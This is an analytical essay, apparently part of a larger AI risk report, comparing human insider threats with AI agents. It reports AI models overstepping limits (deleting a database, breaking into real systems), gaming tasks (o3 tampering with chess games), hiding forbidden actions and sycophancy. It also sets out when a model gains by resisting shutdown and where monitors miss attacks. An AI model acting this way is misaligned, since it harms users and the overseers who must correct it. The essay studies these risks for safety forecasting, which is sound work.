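Much of the evidence suggests that most of these operators did not want to kill more people than they did. The Germanwings co-pilot seems mainly to have wanted to die, and the nine American light-aircraft suicides described in *Copycats* killed only one passenger in total. The flydubai suspect looks like an exception. Such exceptions matter because, as the example shows, once the maximum harm an operator can do is high enough, the average depends almost entirely on the one operator in ten who would do that much.

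Records of terrorism give some idea of what happens without a fixed number of seats. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found that the deadliest attacks follow a power law, a pattern in which attacks ten times as deadly are rarer by a constant factor. By their estimate, the factor is about 24. The probability that an attack kills more than *h* people then falls in proportion to 1 / *h*^1.38, and the average toll among attacks that kill at least *m* people is

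*m* × 1.38 / (1.38 − 1), or about 3.6 × *m*.

For *m* = 300, this gives an average of about 1,100. If insiders who reach the ceiling of a 300-person system followed the same pattern, removing the ceiling would make the average harm three to four times as large. That is a much smaller correction than the example with three million people suggests.

The factor of 3.6 deserves only modest weight, because terrorists have to obtain weapons, recruit helpers and avoid the police. Their record therefore reflects what they could do as well as what they wanted to do.

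Some people who work on software can already do far more harm than a pilot can. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan had put it there after spending more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project. The altered versions had reached only a few test releases. If nobody had noticed, whoever held the key to the back door could eventually have broken into a huge number of servers. Nobody has established who Jia Tan is, or whether the name belongs to one person or a team.

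### Whether institutions can keep an AI agent's reach small

A good argument against reading too much into truncation is that institutions deliberately created many of the ceilings in the record, because they knew that some employees would eventually turn against them. Two American missile officers must act together to launch a missile. Banks have one employee enter a large payment and another approve it. Reactor designers put the core behind barriers that a person in the turbine hall can't open. On this view, the small tolls are evidence that limiting what one person can do works, and developers could limit AI agents in the same way.

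Guarding against an insider should be easier in some respects when the insider is an AI. A developer can run an agent on a computer with no internet connection, log every command and withdraw its passwords in a second, whereas an employer can't stop a microbiologist from taking her knowledge home. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested one version of this idea by treating a strong model as if it were hostile and having it try to slip back doors into computer code. A weaker, trusted model checked the code with a little help from human reviewers. The best combinations of safeguards caught far more of the back doors than simpler checks did, while keeping most of the strong model's usefulness. The models were much weaker than today's, so the result is better evidence for the approach than for any particular safeguard.

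Some of the limits on a human insider exist without anyone designing them. Every new airline employee has one body, a need for sleep and a narrow set of skills. An AI agent doesn't have these limits unless a developer builds substitutes. An agent with the right passwords can work in a hundred systems on the same afternoon, and one model may be competent in programming, finance and chemistry. Where a safeguard relies on a second reviewer, the company also has to decide who or what that reviewer is. If another copy of the same model approves the agent's work, the approval may provide very little protection.

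The evidence on how much access people give agents in practice is mixed. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how customers used its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions. They suggest that most agents at the time had fairly little reach. But 0.8% of a million actions is still 8,000, and the share of irreversible actions doesn't show how bad the worst of them could be.

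The same study found that people loosen an agent's limits as they get used to it. New users of Anthropic's coding tool let it act without their approval for each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. This is understandable, since approving hundreds of harmless commands is tedious and an agent that has to keep stopping is less useful. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Watching works well when trouble is visible and develops slowly, but the flydubai captain had only seconds to act.

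Institutions often add a limit only after something has gone wrong. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. Nothing suggests that the agent was pursuing a hidden aim, so the nearest human equivalent would be a violation or a mistake. The agent could delete the database because it had access to the live data while working on the code. Replit then began to keep test databases separate from live ones, a precaution that many software firms had long taken with their human staff.

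The second premise therefore holds for an AI agent only if its access is about as limited as a pilot's. An agent that books appointments for a dentist has much less reach than the Germanwings co-pilot. One that can send updates to every computer in a hospital group may have more, and death tolls from aircraft can't show how much more. A forecaster would have to estimate that from the systems the agent can change, how quickly someone could stop it and whether anyone could undo the damage. The forecaster may also have to revise the estimate often, because a company can widen an agent's access in an afternoon, whereas a pilot needs months of training to fly a larger aircraft.

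## Many copies of one AI model compared with many separate people

The harm an AI system can do also depends on how many copies of it are running. A company that needs another AI agent starts another copy of a model it already uses, whereas each new pilot an airline hires has a different upbringing, temperament and private life.

A model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Every copy runs from the same weights, so if training has given the model a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, every copy has it. Copies differ in the material they work with, such as their instructions, documents, passwords and the conversation so far. Even two copies with identical input can give different answers, because a model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates.

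Developers run these copies on a very large scale. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Its agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million, and 2.5 million companies used its products. Earlier in the year, OpenAI reported that its programming interface, through which other companies' software uses its models, processed over 15 billion tokens a minute. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so about 45 million people would have to read around the clock to keep up. Several models share this traffic, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many copies of any one model are running.

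Many agents work in groups. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that some people who supervise several fast-moving agents at once find it exhausting. Agents can also supervise each other. Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview mentions a top-level copy of the model that assigns work to subagents and questions them until it is confident in the overall result.

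### A thousand people and a thousand copies

If 1,000 human operators each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of deliberately causing harm in a given year, and their decisions are independent, we would expect an average of one act a year. There is a 37% chance of a year with none, about a 0.4% chance of five or more, and about a 1 in 9 million chance of ten or more. The chance of a hundred or more is effectively zero, at roughly 1 in 10^160.

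Suppose instead that the people are replaced by 1,000 copies of one model, and that a new model takes over each year. Each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out of training with a disposition that makes every copy act, and otherwise no copy acts. The expected number of acts is still one a year, but on average all 1,000 copies act in one year out of 1,000 and none acts in the other years.

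The two cases have the same average number of acts, but their average harm differs if a thousand acts at once do more than a thousand times the harm of one. Suppose that emergency services can cope with 20 attacks at a time, and that each attack does ten times as much damage when they can't cope. In an average year, the people would then do about as much damage as one ordinary attack, and the copies would do about ten times that. Simultaneous acts can also do less harm in total than separate ones. If all 1,000 copies delete the same database, they do no more harm than one copy would.

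A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety for the copies than for the people. If 1,000 people each really had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an act each year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean decade would be strong evidence that they were safer than we had assumed. The copies have a 99% chance of a clean decade anyway, so seeing one should hardly change our estimate. A year of safe flying by thousands of pilots gives us thousands of observations of different people. A year of safe work by thousands of copies gives us a lot of evidence about how one model behaves in ordinary conditions, but only one observation of whether training produces models with a dangerous disposition.

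### The beta-factor model

Real systems fall between these two extremes. Reliability engineers have long had to deal with common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw. Their most widely used method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. If λ is a component's total failure rate, the model splits it in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

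The term (1 − β)λ covers failures that affect one component alone, and βλ covers those that affect all of them together. β is therefore the probability that a component's failure has a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, report that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of β between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of equipment and how well its designers have separated the components.

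Applied to 1,000 agents that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting in a year, the model gives these results:

| β | Expected separate acts per year | Yearly chance that all 1,000 act together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unconnected people) | 1 | practically zero |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% (identical copies) | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The expected total is one act a year in every row. With a beta of 10%, a typical decade would have about nine separate acts, close to the ten expected from unconnected people. A forecaster could study that decade closely and find no sign that the agents could act together, because the chance of a common event in ten years is only 1 in 1,000.

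Beta matters even more when one agent checks another. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful on a task, and a second copy, which has to approve the work, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting it through. If the failures are independent, harm gets past both of them once in a million tasks. With a beta of 10%, the chance is

((1 − 0.1) × 0.001)² + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001008,

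or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared term, so adding a third copy would hardly help.

The model's main weakness, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain, is its assumption that a shared cause always disables every component, when in practice often only some fail. The binomial failure rate model, an alternative from 1977, treats shared causes as shocks that occur at random and give each component a fixed chance of failing. In one of Rausand and Lundteigen's examples, a safety system has three identical components and needs only one to work. Shocks occur about once every 11 years, and each component has a 20% chance of failing in a shock. All three fail in fewer than 1% of shocks, but shocks still account for about 94% of the chance that the system will fail when needed.

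This version probably describes AI agents better. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that an event, such as a badly worded instruction, reaches all 1,000 copies, and that each copy then has a 10% chance of acting. The expected number of acts is again one a year, but they come in bursts of about 100. Such a burst was practically impossible for unconnected people, but here it has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year.

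Choosing a value of beta for copies of a model is hard. Engineers list "same software", along with the same design and the same maintenance staff, among the things that make components fail together. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method for digital control systems because ordinary versions were not designed for software. Two copies of a conventional program with the same input will nearly always make the same mistake, so beta is then close to 100%. Copies of a language model rarely have the same input, and their answers vary even when they do. The standard's range of 0.5% to 10% comes from judgements about industrial equipment, and there is no good reason to assume it holds for language models.

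### Shared dispositions, simultaneous acts and coordination

People who argue about copying often treat three separate conditions as one: the copies share a disposition, they act on it at about the same time, and they coordinate. Each condition adds to the harm in a different way.

If copies share only a disposition, no single copy can do more than it could before. But the organisation loses the protection of colleagues who would object, like those who overpowered the flydubai co-pilot.

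Many copies will act at about the same time only if something reaches them all, such as an update, a shared instruction, a date or a piece of news. The harm is then roughly the sum of what the copies can do separately, plus whatever follows from overloading the people who respond. The copies don't need to know about each other. In 2026 Anthropic assessed several incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In one incident, four runs of the same test attacked the same target. Anthropic found no attempt by any model to coordinate with other agents. The runs behaved alike because they had the same weights and the same task.

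Coordination means that copies adjust their actions to one another. It allows harm that no copy could do alone. For example, a copy that can enter payments and another that can approve them can move money together. Coordinating copies can also spread out over different targets or cover for each other. To do this, they need to communicate or predict what the others will do. Copies might be unusually good at such predictions, since they would tend to reason alike from the same facts, but a copy that doesn't know what another has seen can easily guess wrong.

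Agents that share an environment don't necessarily work well together. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied AI agents that traded with each other by email, using 13 models. About 13% of the 2,583 emails were misaligned by the paper's definition, most often because they contained false factual claims. Excluding false claims, misaligned emails still appeared in 17 of the 20 runs. Misalignment was common, but agents that mislead one another would find it hard to carry out a joint plan.

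A forecaster should therefore give each condition its own probability. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a dangerous disposition, a 10% chance that something then triggers many copies at once, and a 10% chance that the triggered copies coordinate. The probability of a coordinated attack would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the probability of the disposition.

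### How often different models fail in the same way

Most measurements of correlated failure compare different models, because people hope that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on standard multiple-choice questions. When two models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with an expected 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

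Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models.

The agreement affects decisions too. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been unrelated. Some of this agreement is justified, because some applicants suit the job better. The agreement is harder to defend when one model marks another's answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from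 the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

More recent studies found even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be.

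One study also has a human comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same size with a correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

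*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

forecasters who err independently. For the three models, this comes to about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the figure above 1.3.

This evidence bears on harmful dispositions only indirectly, because choosing a tempting wrong answer in a law exam is very different from sabotaging a hospital. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, since exam writers design their best wrong answers to attract everyone. Still, if models from rival companies fail together this often, replacing the checker with another company's model won't reduce beta to zero. Copies of one model share all their training, so they should be more alike than models that share only some of it.

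### How much runs of one model vary

A single run can be a fluke, so researchers have begun to measure the variation directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), for example, takes five runs of each model on a set of hard science questions and pairs every run of one model with every run of another. It then counts how many of the pairs with at least one wrong run gave the same wrong answer.

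Whether a model acts harmfully also varies between runs. Anthropic simulated the situation behind one of its security incidents. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of repeats, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. In another incident, a model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. But when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

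This randomness makes one copy's behaviour hard to predict, but it offers much less protection against a large number of copies. If 1,000 copies met a situation in which each had a 30% chance of doing harm, about 300 would do harm, with only about a 5% chance that the number fell outside 270 to 330. Beta would be well below 100%, because most copies would do nothing, but several hundred would still act at the same time.

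### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A flaw can spread to every copy of a widely used model, as happened when OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Not all of them would have used GPT-4o in those few days, but no training course could change how so many human advisers behave within two days.

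Nobody had intended the change. OpenAI had combined several adjustments that each looked helpful on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

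The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week.

This case supports both sides of the argument about copying. The flaw got past the tests and reached a huge number of people almost immediately, but because every copy had the same flaw, OpenAI could find it in days and remove it everywhere. The outcome depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Excessive flattery appears in ordinary conversations, users complain about it, and most of its harm is gradual. The model also did nothing to prevent its own replacement.

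### Copies in different circumstances

The example of 1,000 identical copies leaves out the fact that they are doing different jobs. A copy planning a holiday and one managing a server have the same weights but may never encounter the same trigger. Anthropic found that one of its models became much less likely to go ahead with an attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

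Circumstances also seem to matter in everyday work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, and defined misalignment broadly enough to include misunderstanding what the developer wanted. After a session with some misalignment, the next session on the same project also had some 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Some projects evidently bring out more problems than others, perhaps because the code is harder or the instructions are vaguer. If behaviour depended only on the weights, misalignment would not cluster by project.

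Variety of this kind lowers beta, since it makes it less likely that many copies will act on the same day. But it raises the chance that at least one copy will act. A company that runs its model in a million different situations tries out a million possible triggers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the risk often comes mainly from a few requests that are far more likely than the rest to produce the bad behaviour. If request *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of doing so, the chance of at least one instance in *n* requests is

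1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

One request with a high *p*ᵢ can make this chance large even when all the others are nearly harmless.

Companies can also make agents' circumstances alike without meaning to, when they give thousands of agents the same standing instructions, connect them to the same tools and update them on the same day. Two banks that buy the same AI product may have agents in very similar circumstances, even though neither bank knows about the other's agents.

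### Early warning, and when it fails

The same formula supports an argument for optimism. Suppose a model shows some bad behaviour in 1 in 100,000 sessions. The chance of seeing it at least once in a million sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

If a model has a fault that appears in one of every 100,000 sessions on average, we would expect to see it about ten times in a million sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions would have only a 1% chance of revealing it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 300,000 sessions. Wide use is therefore far more likely to reveal the fault than the tests a developer usually runs before release. A popular model can complete a million sessions within hours, many of them low-stakes, and the developer can then correct every copy it runs. An airline can't learn as much about one pilot by watching his colleagues, and it can't correct a fault in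 all of them at once.

Developers can forecast some behaviours before they appear. Jones and colleagues took a small sample of requests, measured the probability that each would produce a bad answer, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the highest probabilities. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test requests resemble those the model receives in real use.

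Recent experience gives this argument some support. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview reports that earlier versions sometimes took actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Automatic monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts of coding work. A 24-hour round of tests had missed the most worrying behaviours, and Anthropic found them only when its own staff used the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use also revealed problems that tests had missed, and that the company suspended access until it had added safeguards.

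However, the calculation depends on someone noticing the behaviour. If people recognise it only 1 time in 100, the chance of catching it in a million sessions drops from 99.995% to about 10%. Users complained about flattery because they could see it, but they would be much less likely to spot a subtle weakness in a thousand lines of working code.

Early warning also fails if the behaviour never occurs in low-stakes use. A model may misuse control of a power grid only when it has that control, so we would not see the behaviour even in a billion conversations about recipes. The same is true of a disposition that depends on a date or on a situation that has not yet arisen. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.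 A model that deliberately hid an aim would be even harder to detect.

The warning may also come too late to prevent the harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the computers wouldn't start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Restoring an old version of a model will similarly stop further harm, but it won't recover a deleted database or an emptied bank account. A developer also can't correct copies that it doesn't run. Everyone who has downloaded a model's weights has to install the correction themselves, and some never will.

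Even when a warning comes, an organisation can misread it. If one emergency generator at a nuclear plant fails, the owner will often test the others, find that they work and conclude that the fault was a one-off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) rejects this reasoning. A successful test shows that the other generators work today, but the poor maintenance or bad design that caused the failure may still affect them all. Similarly, if one copy of a model sabotages a project while 999 others behave well, the others may not have met the same circumstances yet.

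### Copycat acts and organised groups

Assuming that people act independently is also too simple, as the rise in light-aircraft suicides after 11 September 2001 suggests. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* also mentions a 1970s study that found more deaths in aircraft accidents after newspaper stories about murder and suicide.

The evidence from after the Germanwings crash is much weaker. The 95% interval for the change in suicide's share of fatal American accidents runs from a 70% fall to a fourfold rise. The nine suicides in *Copycats* were not clustered in time or place, although one happened within four weeks of the crash. German investigators recorded no pilot suicides other than Germanwings in the same years.

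Even with a strong copycat effect, pilots would behave very differently from copies of one model. If publicity tripled every airline pilot's risk for a year, the expected number of deliberate disasters would rise from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the chance of ten or more would still be about 1 in 20 million. Nearly every pilot hears about a deliberate crash, but almost all of them react with horror.

Organised groups are a better comparison for copies that coordinate. Nineteen men carried out the attacks of 11 September, and armies have coordinated far more people. But a group has to find and persuade its members, and each new member might give the plan away. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of doing so. With 19 members, there is a 32% chance that somebody will, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. A company can start 1,000 copies of a model within minutes, and if the model has a harmful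 disposition, nobody needs to recruit them.

By the same arithmetic, one copy could expose a conspiracy of copies, because their behaviour varies from run to run. If each of 1,000 copies had a 1% chance of telling a user about the plan, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be about 1 in 23,000. Models do sometimes report such things. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos Preview received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of carrying them out. For 1,000 copies to keep a secret even half the time, each copy's chance of revealing it would have to be below about 1 in 1,400. If any hints did get out, the plan could work only if people missed or ignored all of them.

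## Aims and persistence of AI agents compared with human operators

Whether copies of a model would try to keep a plan secret depends on what they want and how long they want it for. The Germanwings co-pilot needed secrecy only until he was alone in the cockpit, whereas a spy who wants to keep his job and his freedom needs it every day for years.

Persistence is an agent's ability to keep pursuing an aim after a first attempt, a setback or partial detection. It varies widely among human operators, mostly because their aims differ.

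| Agent | What it wants | When it stops | Human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal operator | To die, whoever dies too | At death, or when colleagues overpower him | Germanwings co-pilot |
| Rule-breaker | To get the job done | When the job is done | LaMia captain |
| Agent with a lasting aim | Something that goes on paying off, such as money or influence | When someone removes it, or its aim changes | Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow |

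A pilot who decides to crash an airliner gets one attempt, because he will almost certainly never fly again even if he survives. The estimate of one deliberate disaster per million pilot-years therefore describes people who each had a single attempt. An AI agent with a lasting aim has reason to survive, avoid detection and try again. It may also behave well for a long time if misbehaving early would get it caught.

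Rule-breakers usually stop of their own accord, but an impossible task gives them no stopping point. *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a test by the research company Trajectory Labs in which about 40 AI agents were given an impossible task and ordered never to give up. They kept trying to get into a real organisation's systems after people had repeatedly blocked them. Their orders made them persistent, and nothing in the account suggests that they had any aim beyond the task.

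### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental aims, which are aims an agent has only because they help it achieve another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. An agent can do more to cure malaria or win at chess if it keeps running, nobody rewrites its goals, and it has money and computing power.

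Carlsmith limits the claim to agents that make plans using a model of the world and understand what gaining or losing power would do for those plans. He expects such agents to have reasons to seek power by default. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. The agent has an aim that reaches beyond its current task.
2. It plans, and it knows that people could switch it off or retrain it.
3. It expects to achieve less of its aim if they do.
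4. All things considered, resisting or hiding looks better to it than complying.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the last two premises depend on each other. Let the agent's aim be worth 1 if it carries on unhindered, *s* if it lets people replace it, and *c* if it resists and fails. If resistance succeeds with probability *p*, the agent does better by resisting when

*p* + (1 − *p*)*c* > *s*, or *p* > (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

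Suppose a failed attempt to resist replacement would achieve none of the model's aims, so *c* is zero. If the model expects its replacement to achieve 80% of those aims, it should resist only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it expects the replacement to achieve 5%, a 6% chance is enough. A slightly misaligned model would therefore have little reason to take the risk, but a badly misaligned one might resist even if it would probably fail.

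Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea some mathematical support in 2021 by proving that, in certain simple decision problems, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. But the theorem is about perfectly optimal agents, and developers don't pick a model's goals at random from all possible ones. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow was more sceptical in 2024. He found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and keeping its choices open, but not towards acquiring resources or improving itself. He thought this supported predictions of catastrophe weakly at best.

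Another objection is that many aims are limited. An agent that wants only to translate a page by noon would gain little from surviving until evening. This is a good reason to build agents with narrow, short-lived aims, but companies also want agents that can run a project for weeks, and training might leave a model with a longer-lasting aim than anyone intended. Developers can also try to train a model to value accepting correction for its own sake. If they succeed, premise 4 fails, even if survival would be useful for the model's other aims.

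Even people who accept instrumental convergence can think that catastrophe is unlikely, because several other things also have to go wrong. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he put it at more than 10%.

### Robert Hanssen and Harold Shipman

People can also pursue harmful aims for decades. Robert Hanssen, who worked in counterintelligence at the FBI, first sold secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979 and continued spying, with breaks, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He stopped in about 1980 after his wife caught him and he confessed to a priest, started again in 1985, stopped in 1991 as the Soviet Union collapsed, and resumed in 1999. He earned about $1.4 million in cash, diamonds and promised deposits. The Soviet Union executed two of the officers he named, although another American spy had also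 named them.

Hanssen searched the FBI's computers for his own name to find out whether anyone suspected him. In the late 1980s the bureau assigned him to study evidence about a possible mole, who was Hanssen himself. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported suspicions about him in 1990, and the bureau did nothing. It later spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, and identified Hanssen only after paying a Russian source for a file.

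Harold Shipman, an English doctor, killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A court fined him in 1976 for forging prescriptions for a painkiller he was addicted to, but the medical regulator let him keep practising. In March 1998 another doctor warned the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated and found nothing, and he killed three more people before they arrested him. He was caught because he had clumsily forged a patient's will.

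Both men did their ordinary work well enough to keep the trust they were abusing. Neither would have appeared in accident statistics, because nothing crashed or exploded and Shipman's victims appeared to have died naturally. They are not typical insiders, because we remember them for lasting so long, and many people who steal secrets or harm patients are caught much sooner. Others are never caught, so we don't know how long such abuse lasts on average.

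The two cases count against a claim in Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers found little evidence for the claim. One of their counter-examples is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

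That example is weaker than it looks, since nobody at Knight was trying to do harm and the loss fell below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Shipman would be a better counterexample, but the reviewers count only harm from a single incident. That definition is natural for people used to studying accidents, but it leaves out an agent that does a little harm many times.

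### How a small chance grows over time

If an agent has a chance *h* of causing serious harm in each period, its chance of having done so at least once after *t* periods is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

A chance of 1% a month becomes 11% in a year and 70% in ten years. To allow for detection, suppose that in each month without serious harm, there is a chance *d* that someone discovers the agent and removes it. The chance that it ever succeeds is then

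*h* / (*h* + *d* − *hd*).

| Monthly chance of removal | Harm within 1 year | Harm within 10 years | Harm ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 70% | 100% |
| 1% | 11% | 46% | 50% |
| 10% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

These figures all use a 1% monthly chance of harm. Detection makes little difference in the first year unless it is quick, but over a decade even a modest monthly chance of removal greatly reduces the harm a patient agent can do.

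The formula assumes that every agent has the same *h*, and it can badly overstate the risk if they differ. Suppose one model in ten has a 10% monthly chance of causing harm and the other nine have none, so the average in the first month is still 1%. Without detection, the chance of harm within ten years is about 10%, because the other nine would never cause harm however long they ran. As with shared dispositions, much of our uncertainty is about which kind of model we have, and running it for longer doesn't multiply that part of the risk.

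The chance per period can also change after a failed attempt, which may alert other people but may also teach the agent something. The flydubai suspect allegedly used two earlier flights to learn the route.

For AI agents, an attempt is a better unit than a month, because an agent can make thousands of attempts in a day and software can check each one. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents inside four leading developers. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, states that monitoring systems caught over 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios.

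Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attempts, and each attempt it misses has a 10% chance of doing serious harm. If the developer shuts the agent down the first time the monitor catches it, the agent has about a 2.4% chance of ever doing serious harm. If the monitor only blocks the attempts it catches and the agent keeps running, the chance is 2% per attempt, and the chance of serious harm at least once in 100 attempts is about 87%. The Trajectory Labs agents carried on after being blocked, so it matters in practice whether a developer removes the agent or only blocks the act.

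### What could persist in an AI model

A person remembers an aim from one day to the next. Many AI agents work for minutes or hours and then end, and the next copy starts with no memory of what the last one did. For an aim to last, it has to come from the weights, which produce it in every copy, or from notes and files that one copy leaves for another. Developers can read these notes, although they may not understand them. Companies also usually replace a model's weights within a year or two.

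An aim could still outlast the model that had it. Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview lists several ways this could happen, including planting weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models and corrupting the data used to train them. It also considers a model copying itself out of the company, or running persistently inside it without permission. *Lessons from External Review* describes how one model could weaken a company's safety systems and a later model could exploit the damage. Hanssen had no such way to shape his successor. But the later model would also have to share the aim, and the developer has a chance to notice between one model and the next.

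### Which human acts AI misbehaviour resembles

Most of the known misbehaviour by AI models looks more like the LaMia captain's than Hanssen's. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a non-profit, asked models to beat a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won one fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to cheat in 36% of 123 runs. In Reason's terms, this is at most a violation, because the models pursued the goal people had given them, but by means those people would not have accepted.

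Some real incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the four break-ins that its models carried out during misconfigured security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A break-in was a mistake if the model believed this, but a violation or something worse if the model had noticed that the systems were real and carried on.

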